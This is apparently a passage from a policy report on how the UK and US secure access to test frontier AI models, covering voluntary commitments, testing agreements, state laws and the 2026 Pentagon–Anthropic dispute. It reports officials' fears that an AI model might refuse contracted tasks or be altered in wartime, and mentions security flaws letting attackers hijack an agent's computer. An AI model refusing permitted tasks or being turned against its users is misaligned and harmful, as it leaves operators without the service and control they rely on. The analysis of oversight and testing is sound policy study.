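Critics of the present arrangement object that companies control its terms. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The MPs listed ten gaps in Britain's framework, including no legal right to examine models and no power to restrict or halt their release. Filling the first of these two gaps would create a compulsory regime limited to access, and filling the second would add a veto.

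ControlAI wants UK AISI to become an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* also supports a narrow bill on frontier AI, but opposes this step because it would threaten UK AISI's standing as a trusted technical body. The success of NASA's reporting system for pilots supports keeping technical work separate from enforcement. Parliament could take both concerns into account by making access compulsory and having another body punish companies that refuse. UK AISI would then have to tell that body when access was inadequate, so companies might still become more guarded with UK AISI's staff.

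A British law would also have limited reach. The committee notes that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models outside British jurisdiction. Parliament can set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but Mythos 5.1 was not on sale there. Parliament could have made testing a condition of selling Fable 5.1, the public version. If the White House had still insisted on going first, Anthropic would have had to launch later in Britain than elsewhere. Whether that prospect would worry a company depends on how much it earns from British customers. A delay would also hurt the British businesses and public services that wanted the model.

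Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI should depend less on early access to models. It could help British AI testing firms become trusted suppliers, set the requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and develop Inspect, its free testing software, into an industry standard. Evaluators in several countries already use Inspect. These roles would give the institute influence that a request from Washington could not suddenly end. But much of the work would concern models already in use, and companies would still decide whether British testers saw new models before release.

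## The United States: testing agreements and the prospect of legislation

American companies build most of the leading AI models, so a US law on testing would reach further than a British one. Congress had not passed such a law by December 2026. Companies still made promises about safety in 2023, began opening their models to government testers in 2024, and extended that access in May 2026, while the president opposed binding rules. The bill they had most reason to fear in 2024 was in California, not Congress. Fear of legislation helps explain what they did that year, but it explains the 2026 agreements less well.

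### The promises of 2023

In July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to red-team new models, which means attacking them as a hostile user would to find dangerous abilities, and to use outsiders as well as their own staff. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and one another. Other commitments covered protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), rewarding people who report flaws, and labeling AI-generated images and sound.

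None of this gave the government a right to test models. The July version also covered only models more powerful than any already released, which exempted companies still catching up with the leaders. In September the White House extended the coverage to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best.

The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, and the White House promised to "take decisive action to keep Americans safe". The prospect of a law was only moderately credible. In September two senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, proposed licensing developers of advanced models. But different parties controlled the House and the Senate, and Congress had failed for years to pass a general privacy law. The companies had also made few promises that would be a heavy burden to keep.

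### How far the companies kept their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company shares information with governments. They searched the companies' own public documents up to the end of 2024 and gave each company a point for every indicator it had demonstrably met. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6 per cent. The whole team settled the rest.

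The 16 companies averaged 53.3 per cent. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3 per cent (25 out of 30 points), followed by Anthropic at 80 per cent, while Apple scored lowest at 13.3 per cent (4 points). The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6 per cent.

Early members of Climate Challenge, the electricity companies' programme, also did more than late ones. But something other than signing early may explain the AI companies' scores. Six of the seven first signers also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and those six took the top six places. Inflection, the only first signer outside the forum, scored 36.7 per cent, about the same as many late signers. Its score is weak evidence, though, because Microsoft had hired most of its staff in early 2024. Some other signatories develop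 few models of their own, so parts of the commitments suited them badly.

A low score may also mean only that a company did not publish what it was doing. Protection of model weights scored worst, with an average of 17 per cent and 11 companies scoring zero, but a company has good reasons not to publish details of its defences. High scores can mislead too. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, many of them because they made no models that produced either. Every company had described what its models could do, and would have done so anyway to sell them. As with the pollution programmes, nobody knows how the companies would have behaved if they had not signed.

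Only OpenAI and Anthropic got a point for sharing information with the government, and both earned it through the testing agreements they signed in August 2024. Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that the other 14 companies had kept their promise to share information. The White House had set up no system for checking whether companies kept their promises, so a company that ignored its promise risked very little.

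### A year of compulsory reports

The government did compel one kind of disclosure for about a year. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents wide powers over industry for national defence. The order (Federal Register, 2023) required developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, how they protected their model weights, and the results of red-teaming. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences. Few if any models released while the order was in force had used 10²⁶ calculations, but companies also had to report on models they were still planning.

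This was weaker than an access-only regime, because companies had to hand over test results but not the models. Until government scientists had written guidance on testing, companies had to report only the results of tests they had chosen to run, so a company that tested less had less to report. The act punishes a wilful refusal to supply information with a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be trivial for a large AI company, though the risk of prison might worry an executive.

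In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent version of the reporting requirement in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would have had to report every quarter and answer follow-up questions, according to the law firm Steptoe. The department had not completed the rule when Biden left office. Donald Trump cancelled the requirement on his first day back in office in January 2025, calling it too burdensome, CIO Dive reports.

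Companies could anticipate the order's repeal, since the Republican Party had promised it in July 2024. A president can impose a reporting duty like this one without Congress, but the next president can remove it just as easily. A company that disliked having to report could reasonably comply for a few months and wait for the election.

### Opening the models to testers

On 29 August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. NIST, the institute's parent agency, said in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that the institute would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding. They still went further than Biden's order, because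 the government would get access to the models as well as reports about them.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) noted that the agreements came amid a growing push for regulation. In the same week, California's legislature passed SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's bill on models that cost more than $100m to train. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass deaths or comparable damage, and allowed the state's attorney general to sue violators.

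OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that the federal government should make such rules. On the day its testing agreement became public, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was important for testing to happen at the national level. OpenAI therefore seems to have offered federal testers access partly to weaken the case for a state law. This explanation fits Anthropic less well, because Anthropic signed the same kind of agreement but had told California's governor a week earlier that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

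The governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 a month later, and in January 2025 Trump repealed Biden's order. The companies did not start to withdraw from testing, which suggests that fear of regulation was not their main motive. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the institute, by then renamed CAISI, had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. An attacker could have used them to take control of the computer the agent was working on. OpenAI said it fixed them within one working day. As in Britain, the testing was useful to the company.

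On 5 May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed testing agreements with CAISI. Developers may give the testers models with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that CAISI said it had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Meta, which had signed the White House commitments in 2023, was not among the five companies with agreements.

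Google and Microsoft had promised to share information with governments almost three years before they signed testing agreements in spring 2026. Fear of Congress is unlikely to have prompted them to sign, since Republicans controlled both chambers and showed little interest in restricting AI. A better explanation is Anthropic's announcement in April that it would limit the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), this alarmed officials in Washington, and in early June the president signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Google, Microsoft and xAI may have expected such an order when they signed. They may also have wanted the government's help because their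 next models were likely to have similar abilities.

### The states carry out a milder threat

Two states passed laws on frontier AI while Congress passed none. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing employees who raise concerns. Developers can be fined up to $1m per violation. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The RAISE Act requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones.

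California now requires each large developer to write its own safety rules and can punish it for breaking them. This resembles the second level of the pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed for whole industries. But neither state can test a model itself or stop its release.

A company that took California's threat to legislate seriously in 2024 was right that the state would act. But if it estimated the cost from the text of SB 1047, its estimate was far too high, because the law that eventually passed did not ban dangerous releases or require audits. Lobbying and the need for the governor's signature had weakened the law, as the economists' models of lobbying would predict.

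Some in the industry made threats of their own. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100m to oppose candidates who favoured strict AI laws. In November it announced that its first target would be Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature and was running for Congress. The threat resembled a firm-specific sanction, but it was aimed at a legislator, who would bear the whole penalty while others saw it. Hochul still signed the act a month later, in its milder form. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20m in early 2026 to a group that supports AI regulation.

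### How a federal override removes a threat

A federal statute can override, or preempt, state law, but an executive order cannot do so on its own, as the law firm Manatt explains in *The Coming AI Preemption War*. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order against such laws, and in January 2026 the Attorney General announced a task force to challenge them in court (Department of Justice, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, 2026).

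The law firm Baker Botts points out that the task force does not by itself displace any state law. The Commerce Department must first identify a law and refer it, and a court would then have to rule against the state. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Winning that case would not remove SB 53, California's law on frontier models. Manatt names SB 53 as another possible target for a free-speech challenge, but considers the administration's legal theories fragile or untested.

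Congress came closer to an override in June 2026, when Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill in the House. The bill would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

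A federal override of state AI laws can make a company less willing to accept voluntary testing. Suppose that giving testers access costs a company $20m, as in the earlier examples, and that refusing raises the chance of a strict state law by 12 percentage points and of a strict federal law by 3. If either law would cost the company $200m, refusing has an expected cost of $30m, so the company gives testers access. If Congress bars the states from regulating AI, only the threat of a federal law remains. The expected cost of refusing falls to $6m, which is less than the cost of access, and the company can turn the testers away.

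The example probably exaggerates how much the states' threat of legislation depends on testing. Neither California nor New York made its law conditional on whether companies opened their models to federal testers, so refusing access might not have changed either law's chance of passing by much.

An override of state laws also makes it easier to keep the promise that Halfteck found in every legislative threat, to leave firms alone if they cooperate. Congress can make that promise and keep it, but nobody can make it on behalf of fifty states, because a company that satisfies California may still face a new law in New York.

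OpenAI proposed a trade of this kind to the White House in March 2025. Developers would give the federal government access and knowledge, and get relief from the 781 AI bills then before state legislatures in return. In August, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat companies with federal testing agreements as having met California's requirements. These proposals are good evidence that OpenAI took state laws seriously. They also show that a company can benefit from voluntary testing by using it as an argument against regulation, whatever the testers find.

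The three-year limit in the Obernolte–Trahan draft would have preserved part of the threat of state legislation. States could have legislated again after that period, and they would have had more reason to if companies had behaved badly in the meantime. But a company that expects the race to be decided within two years would give little weight to a law at least three years away.

### Why some companies want a federal law

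The simplest reason for companies to support federal rules is that one set of rules is cheaper to follow than fifty. American carmakers came to support federal limits on exhaust fumes in the 1960s, after California had set its own and while other states were considering theirs. Congress then barred every state except California from setting separate standards. AI companies can likewise hope that a federal law will replace state laws and be milder than the strictest of them.

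A company that already opens its models to testing has another reason to support a federal bill. If it spends $20m on testing and a rival spends nothing, the rival has an advantage. A law requiring both to run the same tests would remove that advantage and cost the first company little more than it already spends. Its support for the bill therefore does not necessarily mean that it wants tougher treatment for itself. Companies that refuse testing do not have this reason to support the bill.

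Some companies also seem to want regulation for its own sake. Anthropic said it would prefer a federal standard but endorsed SB 53 because it did not expect the development of powerful AI to pause until Washington agreed on one. A company interested only in avoiding state laws would have had no reason to endorse it, although SB 53 mostly required things Anthropic was already doing. By December 2026 the industry was increasingly accepting regulation, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

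### Congress after the 2026 midterms

For most of 2026, a company could reasonably expect Congress to do nothing. In September, McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that more lawmakers were willing to regulate AI but that the process might not be quick. Regulation had much more support among the public. In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek, 91 per cent of Americans said the country should set up safety guardrails for AI. But legislators can ignore a popular policy if few people base their votes on it.

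On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress. They took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from the Republicans, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). AI was one of the issues. Voters approved bans or restrictions on data centres in at least 38 places, and political funds that supported the AI industry got almost nothing for their money, according to a Casey Newton column summarised in *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (Newsroom America, 2026). Legislators now have less reason to fear that funds like Leading the Future will end their careers.

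Democrats plan bills on independent testing of advanced models and on companies' liability for harm, according to *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Claims Journal. Technology shares fell sharply two days after the election, partly because investors feared that the new Congress would slow AI development, so investors, at least, found the threat of legislation credible. But much of the voters' anger was about data centres and electricity bills, and Chuck Schumer, who is expected to lead the Senate, named energy costs as a priority. Congress could therefore pass popular AI laws without addressing model testing.

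The president can still veto any bill. Two-thirds of both chambers can override him, but even if Democrats kept all their seats, they would need votes from about 13 Republican senators and 50 Republican representatives. Claims Journal describes the odds as steep while Trump is in office. It also quotes Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, who thinks a law is much more likely than people expect. Mills suggests that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition, or that Democrats could add AI rules to bills that Congress must pass every year.

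Trump's position shifted during the autumn. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. He may have meant both, if he would sign a mild law but veto a strict one. The journalist Shakeel Hashim, also cited by Newsroom America, predicts that Congress will pass a bill on frontier models in early 2027 and that Trump might sign it.

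A mild law would be easier to pass, but the prospect of one gives companies little reason to cooperate beforehand. If the law only required the same tests that CAISI now requests, a company that volunteered would pay $20m for certain, while one that refused would only risk paying the same $20m later. Fear of legislation can persuade a company to volunteer only if the law would be harsher than the request, for example by including a veto or heavy fines. Those are the measures Trump is most likely to block. The election therefore made a federal law more likely without giving reluctant companies much more reason to open their models now.

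Congressional committees pose a more immediate threat. Democrats will control them from January 2027 and will not need the president's signature to issue subpoenas, which compel companies to produce documents and executives to testify. In October senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, for details of their security practices and of occasions when their AI had acted in unintended ways. They could only request this information then, but as committee chairs they could subpoena it.

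A subpoena is a sanction against a specific firm, and a committee can issue one within weeks of a refusal. It could expose a company that gave CAISI only hollow access, if someone told the committee what the testers had asked for, but it would not give the testers access to the model. If a company defied the subpoena, the House could vote to hold it in contempt, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, would decide whether to prosecute.

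## Exclusion from government contracts: the Pentagon and Anthropic in 2026

In February 2026 the US government tried to cut Anthropic off from every federal agency and military contractor. The dispute was about how the armed forces could use the company's AI model, Claude, not about testers' access. It matters here because officials threatened a single AI developer with a severe penalty and then imposed it, but Anthropic still refused their demand. By December 2026 two federal courts had disagreed about whether the government could lawfully punish the company.

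### What the Pentagon wanted

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms of use always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, knew this when it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200m.

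That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

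On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, the department would label it a "supply chain risk" and stop it from working with the military, the military's partners or any other agency. Hegseth said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the department would be treating the company as both dangerous and indispensable.

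Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the military and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours. It said the military could use its models for all lawful purposes, but that the agreement ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and kept humans responsible for the use of force. In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". OpenAI's terms seem to have relied on existing law and its technical controls, whereas Anthropic wanted a contract that could prohibit uses the law allowed. If OpenAI described its agreement accurately,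 though, the two companies' aims differed much less than the government's treatment of them.

### Two accounts of the risk

Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Anthropic, set out the government's case in a four-page memo. He feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war if it thought the military had crossed one of its "redlines". He also accused the company of wanting to approve military operations, and said its executives had told the department in December that it would have to call them for permission to make an exception. Joel Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that the armed forces cannot plan properly if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

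Anthropic answered that it could not do what Michael feared. Once the military has installed a copy of Claude, the company cannot see users' questions, alter the model or switch it off. An update means replacing the whole model, and the military and its cloud suppliers test each new one first. In court, the government stopped arguing that Anthropic might interfere remotely and argued instead that it might secretly build a flaw into a future version.

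Officials did not behave as though they believed Anthropic was a saboteur. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos, Anthropic's newest model. But the Pentagon's worry about depending on a supplier with its own rules was reasonable. A legal analysis in Lawfare found serious faults in the designation but accepted that Claude raised concerns about the supplier's reliability.

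### What the courts decided

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the government had used two statutes. A 2010 law lets the defence secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive military systems to stop an "adversary" from sabotaging them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives agencies a similar power, which could extend to all federal contracts. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), the government had never designated an American company a supply chain risk.

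In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended all the measures on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. MeriTalk reports that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering with the military's AI supply during a war.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that officials had punished the company for criticising them in public and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She held that the 2010 law was aimed at hidden sabotage, so an open disagreement over contract terms did not qualify. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

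A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority also found no constitutional violation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

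Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The full court had not announced a decision by late November. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018.

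| Measure | Whom it affected | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | All federal agencies | Lin ruled against the agencies that carried it out |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | Any company that did business with the military | Lin ruled it unlawful, and the government did not defend it |
| Designation under the 2010 law | Suppliers to sensitive military systems | Lin ruled it unlawful |
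| Designation under the 2018 act | The Pentagon and contractors working for it | In force, with Anthropic's petition pending |

### How much the penalty could cost

Direct sales to the government are a small part of the leading developers' income. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement had a $200m ceiling and was worth at most $100m a year. In February 2026 the company said its revenue was running at $14bn a year, so losing the agreement would have cost it about 0.7 per cent of that. OpenAI had a similar agreement with the same ceiling, equal to about 1.5 per cent of its 2025 revenue of roughly $13bn. These figures exclude sales to other agencies, but in 2025 both companies offered their products to civilian agencies for a nominal $1.

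The loss grows quickly when other companies have to drop the product too. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2bn, the loss would be at least a seventh of the February figure. The company had an interest in making the harm look large, and its revenue grew fast later in the year, so the true share was probably smaller. But before Lin suspended the measures, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

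Taken literally, Hegseth's order to contractors could have destroyed Anthropic, because the company rents computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all work for the military. The Justice Department later described the designation under the 2010 law much more narrowly. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, its lawyers said military contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers.

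In the earlier worked example, giving testers full access cost a company $50m, including the risk of a damaging finding. If the penalty for refusing is the loss of a $100m contract, the company opens its models only if refusal raises the chance of that loss by at least 50 percentage points. If the penalty would cost $2bn, an increase of 2.5 points is enough. Both figures treat lost sales as lost profit, so the real thresholds are higher. A government's refusal to buy from an AI company is therefore a fairly weak threat by itself, and most of the pressure depends on how contractors and other customers respond.

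The effect also varies between companies. The Pentagon's AI agreement with Google is worth a tiny fraction of Google's revenue. SpaceX, which owns xAI, sells rocket launches to NASA and the military, so it has far more to lose from a ban covering the whole company.

### A condition of purchase or a punishment

A government could use contracts to support its testing requests in a much milder way, by refusing to buy any AI model that its testers have not examined. This would be an ordinary purchasing condition, like requiring a vehicle to pass a crash test. The Pentagon already does something similar. Before it used Claude, it and its cloud suppliers tested the model on the kinds of tasks they had in mind, and the Pentagon could decline to install any version it disliked. Companies accept such testing because they want the business.

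A purchasing condition suits the lower part of the enforcement pyramid. Officials can announce it in advance and apply it to every supplier, and a company that refused can regain eligibility by giving access. Trump and Hegseth left Anthropic no such route. Trump said the government would never do business with the company again, and Hegseth called his own decision final. Tit-for-tat depends on forgiveness, because a company that expects none gains nothing by changing its mind.

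A contract can also address access that is too limited for useful testing. It can specify how many weeks testers get, which version they receive and which engineers must answer their questions, and the government can withhold payment if the company doesn't meet these terms.

But a buyer normally tests only what it buys. The military used a version of Claude with fewer restrictions than the public one, and tests of that version would reveal little about the public model's safeguards. To reach the models that worry CAISI, the condition would have to cover every frontier model a supplier releases. The government could increase the pressure by barring contractors from using untested models on federal work, while letting them use those models elsewhere. Some developers might still prefer to give up government sales. The threat is most credible when the government can buy from a competitor, as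 Hegseth told Anthropic he could.

A punitive designation does more damage, but it is a poor response to most refusals because it would be out of proportion to a late delivery or a missing document. It also deprives the government of the product, and the Pentagon had to give itself about six months to remove Claude. Officials might reasonably reserve exclusion from all federal work for a company that lied to testers or gave them a doctored model.

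Anthropic's response also gives some support to Ayres and Braithwaite's preference for unspoken threats. The company gave up most of its restrictions during private negotiations. After Hegseth set a deadline and named the penalty, it conceded nothing more before the deadline passed. The two remaining restrictions were the ones it cared about most, so it might have kept them even without an explicit threat.

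### Using one power to obtain something else

American courts have long been suspicious of officials who use informal threats to obtain what they could not order. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it thought unsuitable for young people. It had no power to ban books, but it reminded the distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and a police officer visited them to ask what they had done in response. The Supreme Court ruled that this was unconstitutional censorship. AI testers who asked another department to threaten a company would be in a similar position to the commission, although their request would be different.

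The Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this conduct, if it occurred, violated the First Amendment right to free speech. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not use their regulatory powers to coerce others into punishing its speech.

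Both cases protect speech, and a request to test a model does not obviously restrict speech. The free-speech group FIRE (2026) argued in a brief supporting Anthropic that the First Amendment protects Claude's design and safeguards. If judges accepted that view, the government would find it harder to defend an order to change a model after testing than a request to examine it. Lin did not need to decide the question because she found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements.

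A company that refuses testing will probably explain why in public, so officials would have to show that they were punishing the refusal and not the explanation. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that punishing a company for declining to take part in something is not in itself punishing speech. It adds that Trump's and Hegseth's insults were close to an admission that Anthropic's views were part of the reason. If officials had ended the contract quietly, Lin would have had much less evidence.

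The doctrine of unconstitutional conditions limits what the government can demand in return for a benefit, even one it has no duty to provide. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that a Kansas county could not simply drop a rubbish collector because he had criticised its commissioners. In 2013 it ruled that Congress could not require groups to adopt a policy of opposing prostitution in return for money to fight AIDS. A funding condition may define the programme the government pays for, but it may not control what recipients say outside it. By analogy, the government could probably insist on testing the models it buys, but probably could not require suppliers to stop criticising AI policy. It is less clear whether it could require a supplier to open its other models to testing. Its best argument would be that those models share code, safeguards or weaknesses with the product it is buying.

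Officials must also obey the statute they are using. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside a decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if an agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem or gave an invented reason. Lin found several of these faults. Michael finished his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result, and nothing in the record showed that the department had considered milder measures, which the 2010 law required it to do.

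A developer's refusal to allow testing might be a better reason for exclusion than the one the Pentagon used. Officials who have been unable to examine a model have grounds to doubt that it is safe for military networks, and the D.C. Circuit was willing to defer to such doubts. That reasoning would justify keeping the untested model out of government systems, but not stopping a contractor from using it for private customers.

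### The argument over informal threats

*Agency Threats* (2011), by the legal scholar Tim Wu, is the best-known defence of informal pressure, in which regulators use warning letters, speeches and private meetings instead of formal rules. Wu argued that this works best when a technology or business is new and the facts are still changing. A formal rule takes years to write and may lock in an early mistake, while an agency can revise a warning as it learns more. He preferred formal procedures once an industry had settled down.

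AI testing fits Wu's conditions well, since a rule listing the tests for this year's models could be out of date by the time it took effect. But his critics doubt that convenience justifies regulating by threat. In 1997 Lars Noah described "administrative arm-twisting", in which an agency threatens a penalty to get something it has no power to demand. Jerry Brito replied to Wu in 2014 with an objection much like Halfteck's, that threats let agencies avoid public consultation and the courts.

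The Anthropic case supports Brito's point about the courts. Judges examined the Pentagon's reasons only because the company refused and officials carried out the threat. If Amodei had signed on 27 February, no court would have considered whether the department could lawfully call his company a saboteur. But Wu's argument does not really cover this threat. Hegseth wanted a contract term and threatened to use a power Congress had created for a different purpose. He was not holding back a rule until he understood the technology better. A published warning that agencies will stop buying untested models would be much closer to what Wu defended, and a company could challenge the policy if the government applied it.

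### What other developers could learn about testing

Other AI companies now know that the government will impose a severe sanction on a single company even when it needs that company's product. This should make later threats more credible. But a company deciding whether to accept testing needs to know how much refusing would add to its risk of punishment, and that is harder to judge when the government punishes companies for many other reasons.

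Suppose a company sees a 2 per cent chance of losing $200m of federal work if it gives testers access, and a 17 per cent chance if it refuses. Refusing adds 15 points, or $30m in expected losses, which is more than the $20m cost of access in the simplest earlier example. After watching the dispute, the company decides that officials might exclude it over its politics or contract terms whether or not it gives access. It now puts the chances at 12 per cent with access and 20 per cent without. Exclusion has become more likely in both cases, but refusing now adds only 8 points, or $16m, which is less than the cost of access, so the company refuses.

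Anthropic's history would encourage this kind of thinking. It agreed in 2024 to let federal testers examine its models, but this did not protect it in 2026. Judge Lin also concluded from the government's filings that accepting the Pentagon's terms at the deadline would not have protected the company, because officials said they would still have feared secret changes to Claude. Halfteck's point that a threat implies a promise to spare those who comply applies here too.

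Developers remained at least as cooperative in the following months. In April, while it was suing the government, Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos before releasing it to anyone outside the company. Fear of similar treatment may have contributed to the three testing agreements that other developers signed with CAISI in May, but alarm over Mythos would explain the timing equally well.

A company that cannot predict what will anger officials may agree to almost anything they ask, including testing. This fear gives the government influence that it can use for purposes other than safety. When the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI in September to keep new models from British testers, the same fear would have been a reason to allow less testing.

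## Export controls: the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invited AI companies to show the government their most advanced models before release, and ruled out any licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all customers. The export controls lasted 18 days. Anthropic had let American and British government testers attack Fable's safeguards before the launch, so officials were not punishing it for refusing access.

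### An order that ruled out licensing

Trump had a similar order ready but pulled it back on 21 May, according to the opinion site American Courant. Officials had another draft by 24 May, according to a list of government records described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). Officials also argued over how long the government could keep a model before anyone else received it. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* cites press reports that they cut the period from 90 days to 30 to win over the industry.

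Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), required the National Security Agency to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". Because the test covers only cyber abilities, a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing biological viruses would not qualify.

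Developers of covered models could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Developers and officials would select those partners together. The order set no limit on how long the partners could have a model before the public did.

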